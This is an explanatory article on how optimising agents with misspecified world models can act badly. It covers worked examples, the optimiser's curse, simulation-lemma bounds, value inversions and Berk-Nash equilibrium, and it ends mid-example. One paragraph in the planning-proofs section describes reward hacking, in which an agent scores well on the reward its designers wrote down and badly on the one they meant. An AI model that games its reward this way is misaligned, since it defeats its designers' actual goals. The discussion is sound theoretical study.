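# Optimising agents with a wrong model of the world, and how the model's premises can be tested

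## What a model's premises are and what it means for them to be wrong

A world model is what an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and the model may be a written map, a set of equations or a pattern spread through the weights of a neural network. Every world model has premises, which are the things it assumes to be true. When a premise is false, the agent can reason correctly and still act badly, and more planning may not help, because it relies on the same false premise. Statisticians and economists call this problem model misspecification. It matters in artificial intelligence because programs increasingly choose long sequences of actions based on their models' predictions.

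### A planner and its model

For example, a delivery company might use software to pick a route for each van. The software stores a map and an expected travel time for every stretch of road, and it treats every bridge on the map as open. The map, the travel times and the assumption that the bridges are open make up the software's world model.

Definitions of "world model" vary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a narrower definition, in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A network trained only to choose good actions may contain a world model implicitly, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves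 that a sufficiently competent general agent must contain one.

The part of the software that searches for the quickest route is an optimiser, meaning an agent or procedure that looks for the action or policy its model scores highest. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. "Take the bridge" is a policy, and so is "listen to the traffic report, and take the ring road if the bridge is shut". The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. Slightly simplified from Zhu's version, the formula is

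V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) ]

Here π is the policy, s is the situation at each of T steps, a is the policy's action in that situation, r is the reward for that action, and E is the average over all random outcomes. For the vans, the reward could be minus the number of minutes spent.

An average depends on whether it is computed with the model's probabilities or the world's, so every policy π has two values, V_model(π) and V_world(π). The optimiser uses V_model(π) to choose a policy, but the company's average result from that policy is V_world(π).

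### Parameters and premises

Suppose the trip over the bridge really takes five minutes and the software starts with a guess of nine. After a few dozen trips, the recorded average will be close to five. The original mistake was an estimation error, because the model could represent the correct time but had too little data to estimate it accurately.

"Every bridge is open" is a premise, an assumption that no setting of the model's adjustable parameters can change. Suppose a crossing takes 5 minutes when the bridge is open, but in winter the bridge is shut one day in ten, and a van that drives up to it then needs 55 minutes in all to turn back and go round. The software cannot represent a closure, so it records a very slow crossing. Its average rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 minutes, a time that no van ever takes. Data from another thousand trips would only make the estimate of 10 minutes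 more precise.

The error matters when the software compares policies. The ring road takes 12 minutes, so a driver who used the traffic report to choose a route would average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.7 minutes. But in the model the bridge takes ten minutes regardless of the report, and the same policy averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 minutes. That is slightly worse than always taking the bridge, so the optimiser rejects a policy that would nearly halve the average journey time.

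Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, formally define a model as a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. The model is correctly specified if the true distribution belongs to the family and misspecified otherwise. The distinction matters in practice because a wrong constraint adds an error that remains however large the sample grows, as *Local Quasi-Linear Models* (2026), a statistics paper on fitting curves, shows. Chu and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who divided a scientific theory into a hard core and a protective belt that scientists adjust to protect the core. Training mostly adjusts the belt, but persistent, structured errors may require changes to the core.

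Strictly speaking, almost every useful model is misspecified. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* quotes the statistician George Box, who accepted that all models are wrong and advised scientists not to worry about mice "when there are tigers abroad". A false premise matters when it changes which action ranks highest, or how well that action does. The delivery software also leaves out the colour of oncoming cars, but that omission doesn't make any van late.

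### Learning inside a wrong model: a coin

Bayes' rule is the standard method for learning from data. The learner starts with a list of possibilities and gives each one a weight. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under that possibility, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This shifts weight towards the possibilities under which the data were more probable, but a possibility missing from the original list can never gain any.

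Where the weight ends up depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution p predicts data that come from another, q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over every possible outcome y. The result is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if p is zero for any outcome that can happen.

Esponda and Pouzo's example is a fair coin and an agent whose model allows only four chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For 0.6 the divergence, in natural logarithms, is

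0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020

The same sum gives 0.087 for 0.3, 0.144 for 0.25 and 0.511 for 0.9, so the weight quickly gathers on 0.6, the least bad of the four. After a hundred flips with fifty heads, an agent that started with equal weights and applied the rule perfectly has more than 99.8% of its weight on 0.6, even though that value is false.

A bystander who just counted heads would do better. If the chance of heads were 0.6, a thousand flips would give 500 heads or fewer less than once in a billion runs. The data contain evidence against the model, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed possibilities with one another. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, therefore separates uncertainty about which model is right, which Bayes' rule handles, from the fear that none of them is. A central bank has good reason for that fear, since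 none of the models it uses describes output and inflation exactly.

### Other reasons for a bad result

Parcels can arrive late even when the software's premises are true. A change in the world since the company set up the software may alter only a parameter, or it may make a premise false. Roadworks that slow the bridge crossing from five minutes to eight alter a parameter, and software that keeps averaging recent trips will adjust. A flood that carries the bridge off falsifies a premise that used to be true. A premise can also be false from the start, for instance if the bridge has always closed on Sundays and nobody told the programmers. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which classifies the failures of AI agents on long tasks, makes a similar distinction between failures due to a changed or unpredictable environment and failures due to acting on an unchecked assumption, such as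 that a piece of software offers a function it does not have.

The goal may be wrong instead. If the quickest route runs over cobbles and the crockery arrives broken, the model may still have predicted every arrival to the minute. The reward counted minutes and ignored breakages, so a better model would not have prevented them. Zhu's formula separates the reward, which is part of the task, from the probabilities, which are part of the environment.

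### Small worlds and large ones

Could the programmers have avoided the trouble by listing everything that might happen to a bridge? Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded Bayesian decision theory, considered how far such lists can go in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, Savage adds that question to the list, which makes four possible states of the world instead of two.

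This approach works for a decision as simple as how to make an omelette. Savage summed it up in the proverb "Look before you leap", but thought it "utterly ridiculous" to carry it to its logical extreme, where a person would settle a whole life's policy in advance. Even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way. People therefore confine their attention to a small world, in which they can list the possibilities and think each one through beforehand. In a large world they can't do this, and have to leave some decisions until they arise. Savage knew of no general rule for choosing a good small world and left the choice to judgment and experience.

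Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, makes this point against economists who apply Savage's theory everywhere. Nobody would argue, he writes, that Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to that of light do not add up in the ordinary way. Binmore counts games as small worlds, almost by definition, whereas Savage considered chess out of reach. Chess is too big for anyone to think through, but its rules determine what can happen on the board, and no such rules exist for bridges.

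Savage also noticed that one can shrink a world either by merging states, for example by ignoring whether the egg is brown or white, or by leaving out states that seem virtually impossible. The delivery software leaves out the closed bridge. Merging can also mislead, though it looks safer. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his postulates of consistent choice and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world it came from. A model's consistency is therefore weak evidence for its premises. Savage thought the danger of being misled this way was remote, but he could not find a workable test for it and called that "ground for caution".

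### How a narrow task hides a false premise

Binmore illustrates how a false premise can survive checking. However many small triangles Greek geometers measured on the ground, they would have found angles adding up to 180 degrees, as flat geometry requires, and kept confirming that the Earth was flat. On a sphere the Earth's size, the angles of a triangle with ten-kilometre sides exceed that total by only about 0.00006 degrees. But a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

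The delivery software is in the same position all summer if the bridge only closes in winter. Its record is excellent but includes no day on which the premise made a difference. Esponda and Pouzo point out that even an agent with a correctly specified model can keep wrong beliefs about situations that never generate data. Under the error bounds of Richens and colleagues, an agent that is good but not perfect could also have missed low-probability events altogether.

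Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, produced the effect in a trained network. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to give turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. One of them, trained only on shortest routes, gave valid directions 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by randomly replacing some of its turns with other legal ones. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only 69% of its routes stayed valid. With a 10% chance, fewer than one in ten did. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the network's training data included no examples of recovering from one.

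*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a highly faithful map inside one of Vafa and colleagues' models, a larger one trained on random walks through the city. Vafa and colleagues had concluded that their models, including this one, had false maps. This model handled detours much better than the smaller network, but the street map they reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets and flyovers. The model went wrong because it did not reliably track its own position on the map. Errors rose sharply late in a ride when the goal was still far off, a condition that made up 0.1% of states in training-like rides and 5.4% in the stress test. Strengthening the model's internal signal for its current position removed much of the error.

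The finding does not cover the shortest-route model, whose map may well be poor. Even if it is, "misspecified" may be the wrong word, since the network might have learned the streets from more varied routes, though probably not from more routes of the same kind. Someone who sees only a wrong turn may not be able to tell whether it came from a false premise, a gap in the data or poor use of a sound model.

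### Three ways to do worse

"The agent did worse because its model was wrong" can mean three things. A shortfall is how far the real result falls below the model's prediction, V_model(π) − V_world(π). Degradation is a fall in the agent's results after conditions change. A reversal is when a stronger optimiser gets a worse real result than a weaker one using the same model. Proofs, experiments and records of deployed systems do not all establish the same one, so it matters which of the three each piece of evidence shows.

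The vans can show all of them. Suppose the company fixes its model in summer, when the bridge never closes, and stops updating it. A thorough planner searches every route and takes the bridge. A crude one considers only the ring road. These are their average minutes per trip:

| | Model's prediction | Bridge never shut | Shut one day in ten | Shut one day in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough planner | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
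| Crude planner | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

When the bridge is shut one day in ten, the thorough planner does five minutes worse than it predicted (a shortfall) and five minutes worse than it did in summer (a degradation). It still beats the crude planner, so there is no reversal. When the bridge is shut one day in five, there is a reversal, and the thorough planner does worse than the crude one because its search found the route that depended most on the false premise.

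Shortfall and degradation can also occur separately. If the closures had been happening all along, unrecorded, the results would have fallen short from the first day with no change in conditions. If a model correctly forecasts slow winter traffic, the results will degrade as predicted, with no shortfall. The Manhattan detours are a case of degradation. To show a reversal, Vafa and colleagues would have needed a weaker planner that used the same model and got through the detours more often.

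## Proofs about planning: how a better plan in the model can be a worse plan in the world

The reversal with the vans was a single made-up case, but mathematical results about planning are more general. They bound the error in a model's predictions and show when a wrong model must rank some policies in the wrong order. A second example with invented numbers shows what needs explaining.

### A warehouse that holds too little

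A warehouse sells 10 units a day, and its planning software is based on the premise that every delivery arrives 2 days after the order. Under an old rule of thumb, the warehouse has 60 units in stock when it places an order. An optimiser chooses the cheapest level the model allows, which is 20 units, the amount customers buy in 2 days. Holding a unit costs 1 per day, and each unit of unmet demand costs 200. To keep the sums simple, the holding cost applies to the full 60 or 20 units every day.

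The optimiser saves 40 a day as long as deliveries take two days. Then one delivery takes six days. Customers ask for 60 units, which the crude rule would have had in stock, but the optimiser has only 20. The 40 missing units cost it 8,000, as much as it saves in 200 days.

In the model, the 21st unit on the shelf costs 1 a day and never prevents a shortage, because no delivery can take longer than two days. Removing it therefore looks like pure gain, as does removing every other unit up to the 60th. Optimisation removes slack that has no value in the model, but here the slack protected against longer deliveries, which the model leaves out. A less thorough search that stopped at 40 units would have kept half of that protection by accident.

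The optimiser can still do better than the crude rule over a year. A lost sale costs 200 times as much as holding a unit for a day, so a spare unit is worth holding only if it saves a sale more than once every 200 days on average. With one six-day delivery a year, the optimiser saves 14,600 in holding costs and loses 8,000 in lost sales, so it ends the year 6,600 ahead. With two, it loses 16,000 and ends the year 1,400 behind. Both results fall short of the model's prediction, but the ranking of the plans reverses only with two late deliveries. Delays longer than six days don't widen the gap between the plans. If a delivery takes ten days, the optimiser runs 80 units short and the crude rule 40, so the difference is still 40 units.

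### The optimiser's curse

Results can fall short of predictions even when every premise is true. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three tends to be too high, because it is the one with the highest error. An analyst who picks that option expects a value of 0.85 on average and gets zero.

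This effect has been known as the optimiser's curse since a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. It grows with the number of options. The largest of ten standard normal errors averages about 1.54, and the largest of a hundred about 2.51. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 and a 73% chance of picking the best option. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The 2006 paper gave the two disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the curse shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought.

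The optimiser's curse implies that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, but not that options with higher estimates tend to be worse. When all the options are worth zero, picking the one with the highest estimate does no harm, because a random choice would also be worth zero. If the options differ in value but the errors are all of the same kind, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet for an analyst who knows nothing else about them.

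Considering more options can make an analyst's average result worse if the analyst knows less about the added options. Suppose one familiar option is worth 1, which the analyst knows exactly, and ten unfamiliar options are worth zero, with estimation errors like those above. An analyst who considers only the familiar option gets 1. An analyst who compares all eleven picks the familiar one only if the other ten estimates all fall below 1, which happens about 18% of the time, and so gets about 0.18 on average.

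The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, and to pull the noisiest ones hardest. That works if the analyst knows roughly how noisy each estimate is. The warehouse software has no such information about delivery times, because its model treats "two days" as certain.

### How far a small error can spread

Most proofs about planning over many steps give later rewards less weight. They multiply the reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

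V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The weights add up to h = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and one of 0.99 gives 100. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than h.

The other quantity is the model's error, δ. It is the largest difference, across all situations and actions, between the probability of any set of next situations in the model and its probability in the world. A model that leaves out a one-in-a-hundred breakdown and is otherwise perfect has δ = 0.01.

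The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced and Lobel and Parr sharpened in 2024, limits how wrong the model can be about the value of any policy. In the sharp form, with an exact reward function,

|V_model(π) − V_world(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

This follows from running the same policy in the model and in the world side by side. At each step, the chance that the two diverge is at most δ. In the worst case, the policy then earns the full reward in one and nothing in the other from that point on. The fraction in the formula is what a policy earns when each step has a chance δ of ending all reward.

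The same model error can do much more harm to a plan with a longer horizon. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, B is about 0.83, or 8% of the most that a policy could earn. If the horizon is 100, B is about 50, or half of that maximum.

The lemma also limits the damage from choosing the wrong policy. The model underestimates the value of the best policy by at most B and overestimates the value of the optimiser's choice by at most B, so that choice is at most 2B worse than the best policy. Similarly, if the model ranks any two policies in the wrong order, their true values differ by at most 2B.

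These limits depend on the scale of the rewards, so a model with a low error rate can still allow a large loss when a rare event is expensive. In the warehouse, a day on which all ten customers leave empty-handed is about 2,000 worse than a good day, so 0.83 on the lemma's scale is about 1,650 in money.

### When a wrong model must rank some policies wrongly

An optimiser doesn't need exact values. If the model overrated every policy by the same amount, the best policy would still come first, so what matters for the choice is the order. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by rankings. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

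V_model(π′) > V_model(π) and V_world(π) > V_world(π′)

They call such a disagreement a value inversion. The van software had one when it ranked the plan of always taking the bridge above the plan of following the traffic report.

Their main theorem covers sets of policies that allow small adjustments in every direction. A policy here sets the probability of each action in each situation, for example taking the bridge on 70% of days, and each probability must have some room to move up and down. On any such set, the model is exploitable unless it is "trivial", meaning that all the policies have equal value in the model or all have equal value in the world, or "equivalent", meaning that the policies have the same ranking in both.

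The argument is based on the gradient of a value, which differs between the model and the world. At any setting of the dials, the gradient is the combination of small turns that raises the value fastest.

1. If the two gradients point in different directions, some combination of turns raises the value in the model and lowers it in the world. Turning the dials slightly that way gives one policy, and turning them slightly the other way gives a second. The model prefers the first and the world prefers the second.
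2. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the same construction works.
3. If they point in the same direction at every setting where neither is zero, the model and the world must rank all policies identically. This is the hardest step. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the dial settings. Such functions are rigid enough that a pattern holding throughout a small region holds everywhere.

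Restricting a planner to good policies does not rule out inversions, where the policy with the higher value in the model has the lower value in the world. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that inversions exist even among policies within any chosen margin of the best, however small, and among nearly deterministic policies, though the two policies may hardly differ in value. The theorem proves only that such a pair exists. For a stronger optimiser to do worse in the world than a weaker one, the stronger must choose the policy in the pair that is worse in the world, and the weaker must choose the other.

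The same theorem covers reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down and badly on the one they meant. In reward hacking, the inversion is between two reward functions instead of two models. Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but the reverse is not always possible. This is one reason a wrong model and a wrong goal can be hard to tell apart from an agent's behaviour.

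### Short lists of policies

Many planners compare a finite list of policies, such as all the routes on a map, and can't adjust those policies by small amounts. This restriction helps avoid conflicts between reward functions. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that for nearly any finite list and a given reward function, there is a different reward function that never reverses the first one's ranking of any two policies. The proof gradually changes the first reward function into its exact negative. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward function that values some policies equally where the original ranked one above another, but reverses none of the original rankings.

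The slide towards an exact negative doesn't work for models. Probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one, so a model has no exact negative, and a policy's value isn't linear in the probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee fails, because no model can differ from the true ranking of the policies without contradicting it. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns nothing, and a third always falls in between, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every possible model therefore ranks the three in the same order.

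This example involves no exploitation. It shows that a finite list does not guarantee safety, but it does not prove that finite lists are always unsafe. Whether some condition on the task would restore the guarantee is an open question. Even a list of two can be safe or unsafe. For example, the vans' summer model ranks the bridge and the ring road correctly as long as the bridge is shut on fewer than about one day in seven.

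### The safe horizon

Small inversions may not matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε, and count an inversion only if the model and the world each prefer their own favourite by more than ε. They then work out the longest effective horizon at which no such inversion can occur:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The formula follows from the simulation lemma. If the value of π′ exceeds that of π by more than ε in the model, but falls short of it by more than ε in the world, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this reversal is impossible when B is no larger than ε. H is the horizon at which B reaches ε.

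With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. With a tolerance of 0.1, a model error of 0.01 allows fewer than four steps.

No better formula is possible without knowing more about the task, because the worst case can occur. For example, a machine pays 1 per step while it runs and has two buttons, a safe one and a risky one that has a one-in-a-hundred chance at each press of stopping the machine for good. The model swaps the two buttons, so an agent that trusts it presses the risky one. At a horizon of 11, the risky button is worth exactly 10 and the safe one exactly 11.

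The guarantee only excludes cases in which one policy is better in the model by more than the tolerance and the other is better in the world by more than the tolerance. A policy can still be slightly better in the model and much worse in the world. At the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1, the lemma still allows a real loss of up to 2.

In most tasks the damage will be smaller than the bound. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random models of a three-situation task with a horizon of 10 and picked out two that were exploitable. One had an error of 0.81, and its largest inversion was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The other had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger inversion, 4.35, against a bound of 8.52.

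### Which errors flip a ranking

The size of a model's error is a poor guide to the harm it causes, because the harm also depends on what the model is wrong about. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a choice between two actions. The first leads to a prize with probability ½, and the model has this right. The second leads to the prize with probability ½ − ε/2, but the model puts it at ½ + ε/2, an error of ε. However small the error is, the model ranks the second action above the first, when it is actually worse. With a prize of 100 and an error of 0.02, the model predicts 51 for the second action and 50 for the first, but the second is really worth 49.

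The ranking flipped because the two actions were nearly tied, which is also why the loss is only 1. A small error can cause a large loss only if the prize is huge or the consequences build up over many steps, as they do in the lemma.

In the opposite case from the same paper, the model gets a detail of the next situation wrong every time, so its error is 1, the largest possible. The detail doesn't affect any reward, and the model values every policy correctly. At a small tolerance, the safe-horizon formula would still limit this model to barely more than one step of planning. Staying within the formula's limit is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

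Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how the location of a model's errors affects planning in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added noise to chosen parts of the model. Two of the resulting models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one that had noise only on irrelevant details, and 37% of the time with the one that had most of its noise on positions and on whether the agent held the key. Noise on the relevant details also did more harm the deeper the planner searched, which is consistent with the simulation lemma.

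The task determines which details are relevant. Wang and colleagues added a second task in which a coloured marker showed which of two goals was safe. One model had noise on the marker, which had been harmless in the first task. In the second task, the noise sent some agents to the wrong goal, and success fell from 97% to 82%. Another model with slightly more total error was unaffected.

One of their learned models made a mistake much like the one in the warehouse example. Its training data came from random moves, which rarely included picking up the key, and it never learned that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards. The model therefore predicted that the door could not open, so the agent wandered around the first room and never reached the goal. The model's total error was no worse than that of models with which the planner succeeded 97% of the time. Better data would have fixed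 this mistake, so it was probably an estimation error rather than a false premise.

### Searching less on purpose

If a thorough search finds a model's mistakes, a restricted search might do better. Researchers call the problem planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for an optimiser that considers only a limited set of policies. Its loss compared with the best policy of all is at most

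(loss from leaving the best policy out of the set) + 2 × (the model's largest error about any policy in the set)

Enlarging the set can only lower the first term and raise the second. The best size is often somewhere in the middle and depends on how good the model is.

One way to reduce the number of policies that could be best under some transition model is to plan less far ahead. If only the next reward counts, the same policy is best under every possible transition model. With a longer horizon, more policies could be best, so there are more that a wrong model could lead the agent to choose. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on random worlds with ten situations, using models learned from 5 to 50 short runs. Agents did best in the real task when they planned with a shorter horizon than the task's own, and the best horizon grew with the amount of data.

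The same team also trained a model of Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player lands a spacecraft, on 40,000 recorded attempts. They then used this one model to train policies in the form of neural networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks were stronger optimisers and scored higher in the model, but scores in the game itself fell once the networks had more than about 250 units.

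Most of this theory concerns estimation error, where the second term of the bound shrinks as data accumulate, so an agent with enough data can safely go back to a full search. If a premise is false, part of that term remains however much data the agent collects. A restricted search may still help, as the warehouse's crude rule did, but there is no general reason to expect it to protect against the particular thing the model leaves out.

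### Must a capable agent have an accurate model?

One objection is that severe model errors should disappear as agents become more capable, because an agent that does well at many difficult tasks must understand its world. Two theorems support a version of this argument.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue any goal built from up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then fetch the part, then either repair the machine or find an engineer". They assume that its chance of success is never more than a fraction f below the best possible. Anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can then reconstruct the world's transition probabilities. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues, since the choice shows which one is more achievable. For a transition that really has probability p, the error of the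 reconstruction is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

The bound tightens as the goals get longer and as the agent fails less. For an agent that handles goals of 100 steps at 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.075 if the true probability is one half. For rare events, such as the warehouse's late deliveries, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If the probability is 1%, the same agent's error is at most 0.015, so the theorem does not exclude an agent that behaves as if the event never happened. Excluding such an agent would take goals of more than about 220 steps, or more than about 2,200 for an event ten times rarer.

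The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many situations, that the agent can see the current one completely, that it can get from any situation to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Some of these assumptions may be relaxable. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Cifuentes that extends the result to worlds the agent sees only in part. Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not extend to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

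Assuming constant probabilities is a bigger restriction here, because many premises become false when conditions change. As Richens and colleagues summarise an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model, one that represents what causes what. This takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed world. Suppose long queues at a supplier and late deliveries always occur together. A model can predict both perfectly without representing which causes which. That is enough for planning until somebody intervenes to clear the queue, when the model can't be relied on to predict whether deliveries will still be late.

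Both theorems assume that an agent is competent and prove that it has an accurate model of the world. They are good evidence that no agent can succeed across a wide range of goals or conditions while being badly wrong about common events. They don't help to decide whether a particular agent can succeed that widely, since an agent with a false premise can still have a good record on a narrow task.

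### How often rankings flip in practice

A proof that an exploiting pair exists doesn't show how often an optimiser will choose the worse policy in the pair. Counting every pair that the model ranks in the wrong order wouldn't show this either, because optimisers don't pick policies at random. They search for the policies that score highest in the model, and the optimiser's curse gives a reason to expect those policies to be overrated.

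Zhu and colleagues measured the harm from using a learned model in small artificial worlds with 16 situations and four actions. Their agents had a reference action and considered switching to another that looked better in the model. Using the model made the outcome worse in 5.10% of 11,520 such decisions. The rate fell to 0.30% when the agents switched only if the predicted gain exceeded a bound on the model's error. This improvement depends on having a valid bound, which is easier to get for estimation error than for error from a premise that nobody has thought to doubt.

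Rates like these are weak evidence about other systems. Researchers have measured agents exploiting learned simulators in larger tasks, and control engineers have long known that some optimal controllers have no guaranteed stability margin, so a slight error in the model can make them unstable. The theorems in this section also assume that the model stays fixed while the agent plans. Most agents keep learning from the results of their actions, and whether that corrects a false premise is a separate mathematical question.

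## Proofs about learning: why more data may not correct a wrong model

Statisticians and economists have worked out what an agent ends up believing when it learns with a model whose premises are false. The result is simplest when the agent's actions do not affect the data it sees.

### Berk's theorem

The coin-flipping agent that settled on 0.6 illustrates a theorem that the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966. As independent observations from an unchanging source accumulate, a Bayesian learner's weight concentrates on the parameter settings with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if none of them is true. Ghosh (2024), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, points out that these settings do not depend on the learner's starting weights. A learner that picks the parameters under which the data are most probable, without using Bayes' rule, also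 converges to these settings.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short version of the argument. Take two settings, 1 and 2, whose divergences from the truth are K₁ and K₂. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on setting 2 by the probability of that observation under setting 2, divided by its probability under setting 1. The logarithm of this ratio averages K₁ − K₂, so after t observations

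odds on 2 against 1 ≈ starting odds × exp( t (K₁ − K₂) )

If setting 2 is closer to the truth, the odds on it grow exponentially, whether or not it is true.

There are two exceptions. If every setting gives probability zero to something that then happens, Bayes' rule divides by zero and gives no answer. And if two settings are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair and the model allows only a 0.25 or a 0.75 chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the learner keeps swinging between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

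### A bet that gets worse with more data

Lanzani uses a betting game to show what Berk's theorem can mean for an agent's results. In each round the agent bets on heads, bets on tails or stays out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays nothing. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's model allows only a 0.9 or a 0.4 chance of heads, and it starts with equal weight on each. The divergences are

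for 0.9: 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

for 0.4: 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08

The agent therefore quickly settles on 0.4. After 20 flips with 12 heads, the odds are already about 100 to 1 in favour of 0.4. The agent then bets on tails and expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. It loses 0.2 a round instead, a shortfall of 0.4 a round for as long as it plays.

The agent did better before it had any data. The average of 0.9 and 0.4 is 0.65, so it would have bet on heads, which actually gains 0.2 a round on average. If the first flip came up tails, the agent would switch its bet to tails, because tails is six times as probable under 0.4 as under 0.9. An agent whose model allowed only 0.9 would always bet on heads and would make money over time. KL divergence rates 0.9 as the worse description of the coin because it doesn't take into account how the agent will use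 a prediction. But 0.9 leads to the better bet, since it correctly makes heads more likely than tails.

A weaker optimiser with the same beliefs would do better in this example if it never considered betting on tails. It would stay out, because heads looks like a losing bet, and would get 0 instead of −0.2. An agent that hedged against errors in its model could also stay out.

### When an agent's actions produce its data

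In most tasks, unlike betting on the coin, an agent's actions affect what it sees. A shop that always charges a high price learns how customers respond to that price but not how they would respond to a lower one. The best-fitting parameters then depend on the agent's actions, which in turn depend on the parameters.

Esponda and Pouzo handle this by weighting the divergence by the agent's own behaviour. If σ(x) is the share of the time that the agent takes action x, the parameters θ that fit best are those that minimise

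K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) KL( results of x in the world ‖ results of x in the model with parameters θ )

The sum includes every action, but an action the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so the model can be badly wrong about that action without its fit getting worse.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour σ that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes is optimal given its beliefs.
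2. Its beliefs put all their weight on parameters that minimise K(σ, θ).

Beliefs in a Berk-Nash equilibrium only have to be the best the model allows, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, and that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into one. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the definition to tasks in which an agent's action affects the situation it faces next.

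Lanzani's tax example shows how an agent can get stuck. A worker chooses between low effort, which earns 1, and high effort, which earns 2 but causes strain equivalent to losing 0.4 of income. The average tax rate is 25% on the low income and 50% on the high one. The worker wrongly assumes that a single rate applies to every income.

| | Income | Real tax rate | Real value | Value if the worker believes in a rate of ¼ | Value if the worker believes in a rate of ½ |
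|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 1 | ¼ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| High effort | 2 | ½ | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

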